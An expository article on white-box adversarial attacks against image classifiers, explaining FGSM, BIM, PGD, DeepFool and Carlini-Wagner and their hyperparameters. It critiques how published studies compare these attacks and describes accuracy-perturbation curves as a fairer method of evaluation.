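# Comparing adversarial attacks that have different hyperparameters: accuracy-perturbation curves and their limits

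## Adversarial attacks and the settings that control them

An adversarial attack slightly changes an input to a machine-learning model so that the model gets it wrong. The changed input is called an adversarial example. Most of the research concerns image classifiers, which take the pixel values of a picture and return one label from a fixed list. The change to the picture is often too small for a person to see. Christian Szegedy and colleagues first described the effect in neural networks. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) then introduced a fast way to produce adversarial examples in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, and used it to fool GoogLeNet, a large image classifier, with a change about as big as the smallest step of an 8-bit pixel value.

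Researchers use adversarial attacks to measure a model's robustness, which is how well it keeps its accuracy under attack. The measured accuracy depends on the model, the attack, and the values chosen for the attack's settings, or hyperparameters. Some attacks take the size of the change to the input as a hyperparameter, while others output it, which makes the two kinds hard to compare.

Most of the experiments use one of three image collections: MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes) and ImageNet (larger photographs in 1,000 classes). The attacks described here are white-box, meaning the attacker has the whole model and can compute gradients, which measure how a small change in each input value would raise or lower a chosen output.

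### The size of a change

Write x for the original input, y for its correct label and δ for the perturbation, so that the model sees x + δ. An ℓp norm measures the size of δ. For p of 1 or more the definition is

‖δ‖ₚ = (Σ ∣δᵢ∣ᵖ)^(1/p)

Four norms matter in practice. The ℓ0 norm counts the values that changed, ℓ1 adds up the absolute changes, ℓ2 is the Euclidean length, and ℓ∞ is the largest absolute change. If an attack adds 0.3, −0.4 and 0 to three pixel values, the perturbation measures 2 in ℓ0, 0.7 in ℓ1, 0.5 in ℓ2 and 0.4 in ℓ∞. An ℓ∞ limit allows an attack to change every pixel a little, whereas an ℓ0 limit allows it to change a few pixels by any amount.

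Attacks that use the same norm can still measure perturbations differently. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, count a recoloured pixel as one change in ℓ0, but an earlier attack counted each of its three colour channels separately, so the same edit can have an ℓ0 distance of 1 or 3. Pixel scales also vary, so an ℓ∞ limit of 8 on the scale from 0 to 255 is about 0.031 on the scale from 0 to 1. Carlini and Wagner also caution that no norm matches human perception perfectly, so a small distance is only a rough guide to whether a person would notice the change.

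The perturbation budget, ε, is the largest change an attack may make to an input, measured in a stated norm. Robust accuracy at ε is the share of test inputs the model classifies correctly under every change within the budget. At ε = 0, it equals accuracy on unmodified inputs.

The attack success rate is the share of inputs on which an attack causes an error, but studies differ on which inputs to include in the denominator. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) includes all test inputs and counts any that the model already gets wrong as successes with zero perturbation. Accuracy under attack is then one minus the success rate. Other studies include only the inputs that the model gets right before the attack. For a model with 87.3% accuracy on clean inputs and 45.8% under attack, the first convention gives a success rate of 54.2% and the second about 47.5%, assuming that the attack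 corrects none of the original errors.

### Fixed-budget and minimum-norm attacks

A fixed-budget attack looks for an error inside a region of given size. It tries to solve

maximise L(x + δ, y) over δ, subject to ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε and x + δ ∈ [0, 1]ᵈ

Here d is the number of input values, and L is the loss, a number that is high when the model gives the correct label a low score. The last condition keeps every pixel value valid. A minimum-norm attack looks for the nearest error instead:

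minimise ‖δ‖ₚ over δ, subject to f(x + δ) ≠ y and x + δ ∈ [0, 1]ᵈ

where f returns the model's label. Cinà and colleagues treat both as versions of one problem with two conflicting aims, a confident misclassification and a small perturbation. Each family turns one of the aims into a constraint.

For each input, a fixed-budget attack either succeeds or fails at one value of ε. It often uses the whole budget even where a tenth would have been enough, so the average size of its perturbations is a poor measure of how well it finds small ones. A minimum-norm attack yields a distance for each input, and these distances give the accuracy at any budget without running the attack again. Pintor, Roli and colleagues (2021) stress this advantage in *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints*. Authors have therefore tended to report success at a chosen ε for fixed-budget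 attacks and the mean or median distance for minimum-norm attacks. Cinà and colleagues point out that these two numbers cannot be compared directly.

### FGSM, BIM and PGD

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) is the simplest fixed-budget attack. Its entire update rule is

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y))

Goodfellow and colleagues derived the fast gradient sign method by treating the loss as linear around the input x. Under that approximation, a perturbation δ raises the loss by the sum of each input value's change times the loss gradient for that value. If no value may move by more than ε, the sum is largest when every value moves by ε in the direction of its gradient's sign. This solution is exact for logistic regression, which is a linear classifier, but approximate for a neural network, where it tends to get less accurate farther from x.

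FGSM's only setting is ε, and raising it does not always make the attack much stronger. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, ran FGSM against Inception v3 on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images. The smallest ε tested halved the model's accuracy. Accuracy then stayed roughly level until ε reached 32 on the scale from 0 to 255, and fell to almost zero only near 128, where the perturbation also makes the image unrecognizable to people.

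The same authors introduced the basic iterative method (BIM), which takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient after each:

xₜ₊₁ = clip(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xₜ, y)))

Clipping puts every value back within ε of the original and within the valid pixel range. BIM adds a step size, α, and a number of steps, N, which have to be chosen together. If α times N is less than ε, the attack cannot change any value by the full ε. If α is too large, the attack jumps back and forth across the allowed region and misses inputs in between that the model misclassifies.

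Kurakin and colleagues set the step size α to 1 and increased the number of steps with the budget, from 10 at ε = 8 to 20 at ε = 16. Dong, Fu and colleagues (2020) used a step size of 0.15ε for most experiments and 20 steps for white-box attacks, enough to travel three times the budget (appendix to *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness on Image Classification*). BIM at ε = 8 is therefore a rather different attack in the two papers.

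The version of projected gradient descent (PGD) in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) takes the same kind of step but starts from a random point inside the allowed region. After each step it projects the result back onto that region, which in ℓ∞ means clipping. Because the start is random, the attacker can also choose a number of restarts, running PGD from several starting points and counting the input as broken if any run succeeds. According to *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (Croce and Hein, 2019), most attacks benefit from restarts, especially against models trained for robustness, because the restarts explore more of the input space.

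Mądry and colleagues' results show how much these settings matter. They trained an MNIST network on adversarial examples, then attacked it at ε = 0.3 in ℓ∞. Its accuracy was 95.6% under FGSM. Under PGD with a single start, it was 93.2% with 40 steps and 91.8% with 100. With 20 starts, it fell to 90.4% for 40 steps and 89.3% for 100. The model and the perturbation budget were the same throughout, but the attacks used very different amounts of computation. If each forward or backward pass counts as one query, FGSM uses 2 queries per input and the strongest PGD run uses about 4,000. On their CIFAR-10 network, at ε = 8 on the scale from 0 to 255, accuracy was 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under PGD with 7 steps and 45.8% under PGD with 20 steps.

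### DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner

DeepFool, from Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, is a minimum-norm attack built on geometry. Take a classifier with two classes whose label is the sign of a linear score, s(x) = w·x + b. The shortest ℓ2 path to the decision boundary runs straight along w, and the perturbation that reaches the boundary is

r = −s(x) · w / ‖w‖₂²

A neural network is not linear, so DeepFool replaces w with the gradient at the current point, takes the step, and repeats the calculation from the new point until the label changes. With more than two classes, it linearly estimates the distance to each other class and steps towards the nearest. Changing the formula adapts the method to other norms, including ℓ∞.

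DeepFool has two common settings, the overshoot η and a cap on iterations. Its steps tend to converge on the decision boundary, where the label has not yet changed, so Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues multiply the total perturbation by 1 + η. They used η = 0.02 in their experiments, which makes the final perturbation 2% longer. The published algorithm has no cap and loops until the label changes, but Dong and colleagues stop it after 100 iterations. A higher cap can let DeepFool succeed on more inputs, but it cannot shorten a perturbation already found, because DeepFool stops at its first success. The search is greedy, and Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues give no guarantee that it finds the smallest perturbation that changes the label.

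DeepFool looks for a perturbation that changes the model's predicted label, whether or not that label is correct. Pintor and colleagues define the minimum-norm problem against the correct label, so an input that the model already misclassifies has a distance of zero. The average distance over the same test set can therefore differ between the two definitions.

The Carlini-Wagner attack starts from a practical difficulty: the condition "the label must change" gives a gradient method nothing to follow. Carlini and Wagner therefore replace the condition with a penalty. In the ℓ2 version, written for any wrong label, the attack solves

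minimise ‖δ‖₂² + c · g(x + δ), where g(x′) = max(Z_y(x′) − max over i ≠ y of Z_i(x′), −κ)

Z stands for the logits, the scores that a network computes before it turns them into probabilities. The confidence margin, κ, sets how far the wrong label should lead, and anyone who wants the smallest perturbation sets it to zero. With κ = 0, the penalty is positive while the correct label leads and zero once another label overtakes it. The original version of the attack steers towards one chosen wrong label. The Adam optimiser does the minimising, and it has its own learning rate and number of steps.

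The penalty constant, c, sets how heavily the attack weighs success against keeping the perturbation small. Carlini and Wagner varied it from 0.01 to 100 on MNIST. The attack rarely succeeded when c was below 0.1 and always succeeded when c was above 1, but with larger perturbations. They recommend the smallest c for which the attack succeeds, which a binary search can find for each input. This choice came within 5% of the result for the best c in 70% of cases, and within 30% in 98% of cases.

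The search takes a lot of computation, and implementers limit it in different ways. When Carlini and Wagner compared candidate penalty functions, they ran 20 rounds of search with 10,000 optimiser steps in each, or 200,000 steps per input. Pintor and colleagues allowed 9 rounds of at most 250 steps, or at most 2,250 in total. *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018) describes a software library that stops the search once c exceeds an upper limit. The choice of penalty function also matters. The best of the seven that Carlini and Wagner tried was three times as good as the worst. Some researchers use only that part of the attack. The "CW" rows in Mądry and colleagues' results come from PGD with a Carlini-Wagner loss inside a fixed budget, so despite the name they belong with the fixed-budget attacks.

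| Attack | Rule | What each setting does | Perturbation size |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL) | ε: distance that each value moves | Input |
| BIM | xₜ₊₁ = clip(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL)) | ε: radius of the allowed region; α: length of a step; N: number of steps | Input |
| PGD | BIM's step from a random start, then projection onto the region | ε, α and N as in BIM; restarts: number of random starting points tried | Input |
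| DeepFool | Step to the nearest boundary of a linear approximation; repeat | η: extra length that carries the point over the boundary; iteration cap: when to give up | Result |
| Carlini-Wagner | Minimise ‖δ‖₂² + c · g(x + δ) | c: weight on causing an error; search rounds: how finely to tune c; κ: required lead of the wrong label; learning rate and steps: how far the optimiser gets | Result |

### Why an attack gives only an upper bound

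One adversarial example within ε shows that a model is not robust at that input. Showing that the model is robust there requires ruling out every point within ε, and an attack tests only the few points on its path. An attack can therefore fail even when an adversarial example exists, so accuracy under attack is always at least as high as robust accuracy. For the same reason, a minimum-norm attack never returns a distance shorter than the true minimum. Carlini and Wagner contrast attacks with mathematical proof, which gives a lower bound on robustness but, when they wrote, was much harder to carry out and always needed approximations.

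The bound holds only if the adversarial examples are valid, meaning that each perturbation stays within ε and keeps every pixel in range. Rounding can also undo a very small perturbation, because a stored image allows only 256 levels per value. Carlini and Wagner round the images before counting successes.

If the adversarial examples are valid, too few steps, too small a c or too low an iteration cap can only make a model look safer than it is. Defensive distillation, a retraining method meant to harden networks, is the best-known early case. Its initial evaluation found that it cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner's attacks then succeeded on every image, with or without distillation. A minimum-norm attack doesn't limit the perturbation size, so a 100% success rate is weak evidence on its own. Carlini and Wagner also considered the sizes of the perturbations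 and concluded that distillation adds little security.

Mądry and colleagues point to an earlier defence, tested only with FGSM, that had a reported accuracy of 70% at ε = 0.7. An attacker who may change every pixel by more than 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1 can turn any image into the same uniform grey. The classifier must give these identical images the same label, so its robust accuracy cannot exceed the share of inputs for which that label is correct.

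Careful evaluations still leave a gap between the claimed accuracy and the accuracy measured later, but a smaller one. Pintor and colleagues list a claimed accuracy of 89.6% for the Mądry MNIST model, against 88.0% in the best evaluation up to 2021. For a CIFAR-10 model by Yair Carmon and colleagues, the claimed accuracy was 62.5%, against 59.5% in the best later evaluation.

### Comparing attacks and comparing models

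Attack results can be arranged in a table with a row for each attack, a column for each model, and the accuracy under attack at a single perturbation budget in each cell. One use of the table is to compare attacks. The lowest accuracy in a column identifies the strongest attack on that model at that budget, whatever the model's true robust accuracy. A fair comparison between methods also requires comparable effort, since PGD with 20 restarts should beat PGD with one. Cinà and colleagues compare attacks and average over several models so that an attack tailored to one of them does not automatically rank first.

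Reading along a row compares models, but each accuracy is only an upper bound on robust accuracy, so the row may rank the models wrongly. If an attack leaves model A at 60% and model B at 55%, their robust accuracies could still be 40% and 50%, which would make B the safer model. To rank the models, one needs the strongest available attack on each, and the attack or its settings may differ between models. Settings that work well on one network can fail on another, so using one attack with identical settings on every model can create differences in the row that come from how well the attack was tuned for each.

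## The 2015 comparison of DeepFool with the fast gradient sign method

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes the perturbation size, ε, as an input, whereas DeepFool computes a size for each image. To compare the two, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues raised ε until FGSM reached a chosen success rate, then compared the sizes of the two methods' perturbations.

### Average robustness and the 90% rule

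They summarised each attack on each network by one number, the average robustness:

ρ̂ = (1/∣D∣) · Σ ‖r̂(x)‖₂ / ‖x‖₂, summed over all images x in D

D is the test set and r̂(x) is the perturbation that the attack found for image x. A value of 0.02 means the perturbation is on average 2% as long as the image, with both treated as vectors of pixel values. Dividing by the image's length makes the measure depend on brightness, so a perturbation of length 0.5 counts as 0.1 on an image of length 5 but as 0.05 on a brighter image of length 10.

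The experiments covered six networks. For MNIST, the authors trained a fully connected network and a LeNet, an early design that scans the image with small filters. For CIFAR-10, they trained another LeNet and a Network in Network (NIN), a later design of the same type. For ImageNet, they attacked two pre-trained networks, CaffeNet and GoogLeNet, using the validation images.

They knew of no general rule for choosing FGSM's ε, so for each network they used the smallest value at which the network misclassified 90% of the images. On some datasets, FGSM could not reach 100% even with a very large ε. The paper does not state whether the 90% includes images that the network already got wrong. If it does, FGSM had to overturn only about 83% of CaffeNet's correct answers, because CaffeNet misclassified 42.6% of the images before any attack.

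| Network | DeepFool, ℓ2 | FGSM, ℓ2 | Ratio | DeepFool, ℓ∞ | FGSM, ℓ∞ | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet (MNIST) | 0.20 | 1.0 | 5.0 | 0.10 | 0.26 | 2.6 |
| Fully connected (MNIST) | 0.11 | 0.39 | 3.5 | 0.04 | 0.11 | 2.8 |
| NIN (CIFAR-10) | 0.023 | 0.12 | 5.2 | 0.008 | 0.024 | 3.0 |
| LeNet (CIFAR-10) | 0.030 | 0.13 | 4.3 | 0.015 | 0.028 | 1.9 |
| CaffeNet (ImageNet) | 0.0027 | 0.035 | 13 | – | – | – |
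| GoogLeNet (ImageNet) | 0.0019 | 0.047 | 25 | – | – | – |

The paper describes DeepFool's perturbations as 5 times smaller than FGSM's, which is about right for the four smaller networks in ℓ2, but the gap is much wider on ImageNet. The ℓ∞ columns use the ℓ∞ version of DeepFool and give the largest change in each image divided by the image's largest pixel value. DeepFool's perturbations were still smaller on all four networks, but by a factor of 1.9 to 3.0. Some of the ℓ2 gap therefore probably came from judging FGSM in a norm that it is not designed to minimise.

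The paper also includes an older attack by Szegedy and colleagues, which searches for a small perturbation on each image by solving a series of penalised optimisation problems. Its perturbations were 4% to 30% larger than DeepFool's on the four smaller networks, so DeepFool's advantage in size was modest against another method that adapts to each image. DeepFool was much faster, taking 1.1 seconds per image on the NIN, compared with more than 50 seconds for the older attack.

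FGSM was faster still, at 0.18 seconds per image on the NIN. Across the six networks, DeepFool took about 4 to 10 times as long as FGSM. DeepFool usually finished in fewer than three iterations, but each iteration computes a gradient for every class it considers. DeepFool therefore used more computation than FGSM in this comparison, and it also had a separate stopping point for each image.

### One budget for every image

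The 90% rule makes the success rates similar, at 90% for FGSM and in principle 100% for DeepFool. But FGSM must use one ε for the whole test set, and the harder images determine how large that ε has to be.

Suppose, for example, that two attacks need exactly the same perturbation on each of ten images: 0.01 on the easiest, 0.02 on the next, and so on up to 0.10. If we measure the first attack by its average perturbation over the ten images, the result is 0.055. If we measure the second by the smallest single ε that breaks nine of the ten, the result is 0.09. The second attack appears to need a perturbation 1.6 times as large only because we measured it differently.

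The same effect must account for part of the gap in the ℓ∞ results, unless every image was equally far from the decision boundary. Searching for the smallest ε that works on each image would have removed this effect, and any remaining gap would have come from the difference between taking one gradient step and taking several. The published averages do not show how much of the gap each cause explains.

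Oversized perturbations also affected the paper's training experiments. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues trained the MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks for five more passes over adversarial versions of the training images. With DeepFool's images, the average robustness of the MNIST networks rose by 50% and that of the NIN by about 40%. With FGSM's images, robustness sometimes fell, and the NIN's error on clean images was 21.2%, compared with 11.2% after training with DeepFool's. The researchers suspected that FGSM's perturbations were too large. To test this, they multiplied DeepFool's perturbations by 2 and by 3 before training, and the resulting networks were less robust.

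The DeepFool paper then used both attacks to measure the robustness of one retrained NIN. FGSM overstated the benefit of the retraining and missed a drop in robustness that DeepFool detected after the first pass. DeepFool's measurement is more trustworthy because its smaller perturbations give a tighter upper bound on the true distance to the decision boundary. A tighter bound can still give the wrong trend if the attack works better on one version of the network than on another.

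### A linear classifier on which each attack wins

The choice of norm can decide the winner even when both attacks work perfectly. Take a classifier with two input values and the score

s(x) = x₁ + 7x₂ + b

Suppose that the score is −4 for some input, so an attack has to add 4 to reach the decision boundary. (A slightly larger change then crosses it.) DeepFool in its ℓ2 form moves along the weights (1, 7):

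δ = 4 · (1, 7) / (1² + 7²) = (0.08, 0.56)

FGSM moves both values by the same amount. Since the weights add up to 8, it needs ε = 4/8 = 0.5:

δ = (0.5, 0.5)

Both changes add exactly 4, because 0.08 + 7 × 0.56 = 4 and 0.5 + 7 × 0.5 = 4.

| Attack | Change | ℓ2 size | ℓ∞ size |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFool (ℓ2 form) | (0.08, 0.56) | 0.566 | 0.56 |
| FGSM | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.707 | 0.50 |

DeepFool wins in ℓ2 and FGSM in ℓ∞, and neither result can be improved. Balda, Behboodi and Mathar (2018), in *Perturbation Analysis of Learning Algorithms*, derive the smallest size that a perturbation can have when the score is linear:

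smallest ‖δ‖ₚ = ∣s(x)∣ / ‖w‖_q, where q = p/(p − 1)

For ℓ2, q is also 2, and the formula gives 4/√50 = 0.566. For ℓ∞, q is 1, and the formula gives 4/8 = 0.5. With budgets smaller than these, no perturbation changes the label. Balda and colleagues point out that FGSM may therefore leave the label unchanged, while DeepFool may produce a visible change.

The ranking also reverses with the choice of norm when both attacks have the same budget. Under an ℓ∞ limit of 0.52, FGSM succeeds, but DeepFool's ℓ2 solution exceeds the limit. Under an ℓ2 limit of 0.6, DeepFool succeeds, but FGSM fails because it can change each value by only about 0.42, which adds 3.4 of the 4 it needs.

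In this linear case, the ℓ∞ version of DeepFool produces (0.5, 0.5), the same change as FGSM with the right ε. Any difference between them on a neural network must come from curvature, DeepFool's repeated steps or the choice of FGSM's ε. With d input values and no zero weights, FGSM's change is longer in ℓ2 norm than that of the ℓ2 version of DeepFool by a factor of √d · ‖w‖₂ / ‖w‖₁. This factor is 1.25 in the example and 1 when all weights have the same size. When one weight dominates, it approaches √d, which is 28 for the 784 pixels of an MNIST image.

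### Three ways to reduce the comparison to one number

Researchers usually compare attacks in one of three ways, and the choice tends to help one kind of attack.

| Comparison | Held equal | Reported result | Tends to favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success at equal ε | Perturbation budget | Share of images broken | Fixed-budget attacks |
| Perturbation at equal success | Success rate | Size of the perturbations | Minimum-norm attacks |
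| Mean or median distance | Set of images | Typical size of the perturbations | Minimum-norm attacks |

Comparing success rates at equal ε suits a fixed-budget attack because it uses all its computation to cause an error within ε. A minimum-norm attack has to find an error and also shorten the perturbation. If it stops at 1.01ε on some image, that counts as a failure, even though a slightly better search might have succeeded.

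Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues compared perturbations at equal success rates, a method that has the shared-budget problem described above. The target success rate also matters, because at 99% a few very difficult images can raise the ε that a fixed-budget attack applies to all the others.

The mean distance puts a fixed-budget attack at an even greater disadvantage if the researchers chose its ε without regard to success. The mean also depends on how a study treats failures. Suppose one attack breaks three images at distances of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9, while another breaks the first two at the same distances and fails on the third. Averaging over successes alone gives 0.4 for the first attack and 0.15 for the second, so the attack that failed on an image looks better. The median avoids this problem if failures count as infinite distances, but it ignores how much larger the distances are for the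 harder half of the images.

These comparisons can disagree even when both attacks give a distance for each image, because they emphasize different parts of the distribution of distances. Suppose attack A breaks five images at a distance of 3 each, and attack B breaks them at 1, 1, 1, 5 and 5. B has the smaller mean (2.6 against 3) and median (1 against 3). At ε = 2, B breaks three images and A breaks none. At ε = 4, A breaks all five and B breaks only three. To reach 80% success, A needs a distance of 3 and B needs 5.

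### Matched numbers that mean different things

Papers sometimes use the same parameter value for two attacks even though it cannot mean the same thing for both. *Traits & Transferability of Adversarial Examples against Instance Segmentation & Object Detection* (Gurbaxani and Mishra, 2018) tested whether images that fool a classifier also fool systems that locate objects. It used FGSM with ε = 0.3 and DeepFool with 50 iterations and "ε set to 0.3". DeepFool as published has no perturbation budget, and the paper does not explain what ε controls in its DeepFool attack.

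The two attacks also had different goals. FGSM had to make the classifier label the image "tennis ball", while DeepFool could cause any change of label, which is easier. Gurbaxani and Mishra state that DeepFool's perturbations were smaller and about as effective, but they illustrate this with example images and give no norms or success rates. Their main question was whether the adversarial images carry over to other systems, so a loose comparison of attacks matters less than it would in a benchmark.

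Comparing attacks at a matched success rate is easier to defend, but it can still mislead. In *Robustness via Deep Low-Rank Representations*, Sanyal, Kanade and colleagues (2018) studied a training method that pushes a network's internal representations towards a low-dimensional space. They measured the perturbation needed for a 99% misclassification rate on a sample of CIFAR-10 test images, using the same relative ℓ2 measure as the DeepFool paper. The attacks were DeepFool and two iterative forms of FGSM, one of which steers the image towards the label with the lowest predicted probability.

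On the standard network, DeepFool needed the smallest perturbation, 0.016, compared with 0.021 for ordinary iterative FGSM and 0.024 for the least-likely version. On a network trained with the new method, DeepFool needed the largest, 0.17, compared with 0.060 for ordinary iterative FGSM and 0.11 for the least-likely version. The new network therefore looks about 11 times as robust as the standard one under DeepFool, but only about 3 times as robust under ordinary iterative FGSM.

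Another result in the same study suggests that DeepFool was failing on the new network. To check for gradient masking, in which a model's gradients become useless to an attack although the model is no more robust, Sanyal and colleagues also built perturbations on the standard network and applied them to the new one. DeepFool perturbations built this way reached the target success rate at an average size of 0.047, compared with 0.17 when DeepFool had direct access to the new network. An attacker with full access could have used these perturbations too, so 0.17 greatly overstates the distance to the nearest error. Matching the success rate did not reveal this problem.

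### The 2025 PeerJ study

Ten years after the DeepFool paper, Zarras et al. (*Testing the limits*, *PeerJ Computer Science*, 2025) compared FGSM, PGD, DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner on five kinds of network, using MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing). They chose the settings from common practice "to ensure fair comparisons" and kept them fixed for all models. FGSM and PGD had a perturbation budget, while DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner had iteration limits. Zarras et al. did not put the four attacks on a common scale of perturbation size or computation.

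The study reports accuracy and several related measures before and after each attack. It gives no perturbation sizes. The changes in accuracy on MNIST, in percentage points, were:

| Network | FGSM | PGD | DeepFool | Carlini-Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | −68 | −33 | −91 | −11 |
| LeNet | −11 | −1 | −93 | −6 |
| Simple convolutional network | −84 | −86 | −72 | −86 |
| MobileNetV2 | −8 | −3 | −96 | −17 |
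| VGG11 | −4 | −15 | −93 | −2 |

(LeNet's reported accuracy before the attack was 91%, so a fall of 93 points is impossible and at least one of the two figures must be wrong.)

Zarras et al. conclude that DeepFool had the greatest effect overall. On MNIST this is true for four of the five networks, but an attack without a perturbation budget should beat one with a budget if nobody measures how much each image changed. They also found DeepFool's changes easier to see than those of the other attacks, which fits this explanation. DeepFool looked better in 2025 because its success rate was higher, apparently with larger perturbations, whereas in 2015 it looked better because its perturbations were smaller at a similar success rate.

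Other results also suggest that the attacks' settings affected the comparison. PGD lowered the fully connected network's accuracy by 33 points, while FGSM lowered it by 68. PGD should rarely do so much worse than the single-step FGSM if it has the same budget and enough well-chosen steps. A smaller budget for PGD, or steps too short to use the budget, would produce this pattern. Zarras et al. instead look for explanations mostly in the design of the networks, such as their depth and the way they process neighbouring pixels.

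Carlini-Wagner's low scores are even harder to attribute to the networks. The attack succeeded on every image in its inventors' tests, yet here VGG11 lost only 2 points on MNIST. The attack minimises its objective by following gradients, as Zarras et al. explain, which contradicts their suggestion that simpler models resisted it because it does not rely heavily on gradients. It is more likely that the search ended too early. Zarras et al. acknowledge that they did not tune PGD's step size or Carlini-Wagner's optimisation limits for each model, and that doing so could have made the attacks stronger.

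DeepFool's settings differed from the original ones too. Zarras et al. used an overshoot of 0.000001, where Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues had used 0.02. Such a small overshoot can leave the image so close to the boundary that rounding restores the original label. Zarras et al. also averaged the results of five runs of each attack, which reduces random variation but cannot correct an unequal choice of settings, because the settings are the same in all five runs.

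The 2025 study therefore has the same problem as the 2015 comparison, and in one respect it is worse. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues at least matched success rates approximately and reported the perturbation sizes, so a reader can see what the comparison left unequal. According to PeerJ's *Review History* (2025), one reviewer noticed in the second round that the manuscript omitted the hyperparameters, and the journal asked for minor revisions. In the published reviews, no reviewer asked whether the settings made the four attacks comparable.

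## The accuracy-perturbation curve of Šircelj and Skočaj

The PeerJ study compared four attacks without reporting how much each one changed the images. Šircelj and Skočaj (2020) had objected to comparisons of this kind five years earlier in *Accuracy-Perturbation Curves for Evaluation of Adversarial Attack and Defence Methods*, which appeared at the International Conference on Pattern Recognition. Šircelj (2019) had written a master's thesis on the subject the year before, *An experimental evaluation of adversarial examples and methods of defense*.

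Šircelj and Skočaj complained that earlier work compared attacks whose perturbations differed in size. Larger perturbations cause more errors, so such a comparison favours whichever attack changes the images most. On their conference poster, they also complained that evaluations focus only on error rates of 100%, although 50% would already be a problem in the real world.

One remedy for the first complaint is to make all perturbations the same size. *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) did this in one experiment by keeping only the sign of each change and multiplying it by 0.02. Four test models averaged 81.8% accuracy on the clean images. With BIM perturbations, accuracy was 63.3% when the researchers had generated them one way and 13.2% when they had used another, and size cannot explain the gap.

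But rescaling can also alter the attack. In the linear example from the previous section, it would turn DeepFool's change of (0.08, 0.56) into two equal changes, which is what FGSM produces. Šircelj and Skočaj instead left the perturbations as they were and plotted accuracy against their size.

### The experiments

Šircelj and Skočaj ran each attack with different hyperparameters, so one attack on one classifier produced many pairs of perturbation size and accuracy. They used FGSM, BIM, AutoPGD (a version of PGD that adjusts its step size as it runs) and DeepFool, the only minimum-norm attack of the four.

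The images came from MNIST and CIFAR-10. The five classifiers were simple even for 2020: logistic regression, a multilayer perceptron (a fully connected network), two convolutional networks, and a radial basis function network, which scores an image by its distance from a set of reference points. The gradients of a radial basis function network can become tiny far from those points, so high accuracy under attack may be a sign of gradient masking.

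When two classifiers face the same attack, the more robust one has the curve that stays high up to larger perturbations. For example, if classifier A's accuracy collapses at a perturbation of 1 and B's at 2, B is more robust against that attack. The curves of two attacks on the same classifier can also be compared, and the stronger attack has the lower curve.

The poster describes the vertical axis as "relative accuracy", which presumably means accuracy under attack divided by accuracy on clean images. If so, every curve starts at 1, however accurate the classifier is on clean images. Suppose an attack reduces one model's accuracy from 98% to 49% and another's from 60% to 36%. Their relative accuracies are 0.5 and 0.6, so the second model looks better even though it classifies fewer images correctly both with and without the attack. This matters when the classifiers range from logistic regression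 to convolutional networks, because their clean accuracies on CIFAR-10 are likely to differ widely.

Šircelj and Skočaj also tested a convolutional network trained on adversarial examples. They called it CNN1BIM, which suggests that BIM produced the training examples. Its curves showed greater robustness than before the adversarial training. Since BIM was also one of the test attacks, the results under DeepFool are stronger evidence of a general improvement than those under BIM.

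The researchers also surveyed people, and the poster summarizes the result as "Humans win!" It gives no accuracies or number of participants, but the phrase probably means that people recognized the images better than the classifiers did. Human accuracy is a useful reference on this kind of plot because if people also fail at some perturbation size, the attack has destroyed the picture, and a classifier's error there is hardly a fault.

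The comparison was uneven, though, because the attacks computed their perturbations from the classifiers' gradients, and nobody searched for the small changes that would confuse people most. The survey can therefore show that people cope better than classifiers with perturbations aimed at classifiers, but it cannot measure how people would do against the perturbations that are worst for them.

### Scattered points and the min-max wrap

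If ε is the only setting that varies, the points usually form a recognizable curve. When the step size and number of steps also vary, the points form a cloud, because two runs can change the images by the same amount but cause very different numbers of errors. Šircelj and Skočaj compare such clouds using a min-max wrap, which encloses the points between an upper and a lower edge. The lower edge, the min wrap, represents the worst case for the classifier.

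Suppose that several runs of an attack produce perturbations of about the same size. Across these runs, classifier C's accuracy varies between 0.30 and 0.80, and D's between 0.45 and 0.65. D has the higher lower edge, but C has the higher upper edge. The lower edge is the better basis for comparing robustness because an attacker can choose the settings, and C's accuracy of 0.80 only reflects a poor choice. The distance between the edges is still useful because it measures how much a careless choice of settings could distort a comparison at that perturbation size.

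There are several ways to draw an edge through scattered points. Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Performance Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks*, published a complete recipe:

1. Choose a range of perturbation sizes, such as 0 to 3.0 in ℓ2 for MNIST.
2. Divide it into equal intervals. They tried 5, 10 and 20.
3. Run the attack with many settings and keep the highest success rate in each interval.
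4. Join the remaining points with straight lines or fit a polynomial through them.
5. Compute the area under the result.

Keeping the highest success rate is the same as keeping the lowest accuracy, so the result closely resembles a min wrap. Wu and colleagues justify this approach with the example of an attacker trying to fool an intrusion detection system. The attacker has to keep perturbations small while security staff are watching but can use larger ones when the system runs unattended. An attacker who can rehearse in a simulation will learn the best settings for each situation instead of using one compromise setting for both.

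They also found that which of two attacks is stronger can depend on perturbation size, even after this tuning. On CIFAR-10, the momentum iterative attack, which carries part of each step's direction over into the next, was stronger than BIM until success rates came close to 100%, where the curves crossed. Correct measurements at different perturbation sizes could therefore lead two studies to opposite conclusions about which attack is better.

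The recipe has its own weaknesses. With five intervals between 0 and 3.0, two points in the same interval can differ in size by almost 0.6. Larger perturbations usually succeed more often, so the best point in an interval tends to lie near its upper end. Fitted polynomials of order below five also produced success rates above 100% or below 0%. Wu and colleagues use order five by default but recommend straight lines when there are five intervals or fewer.

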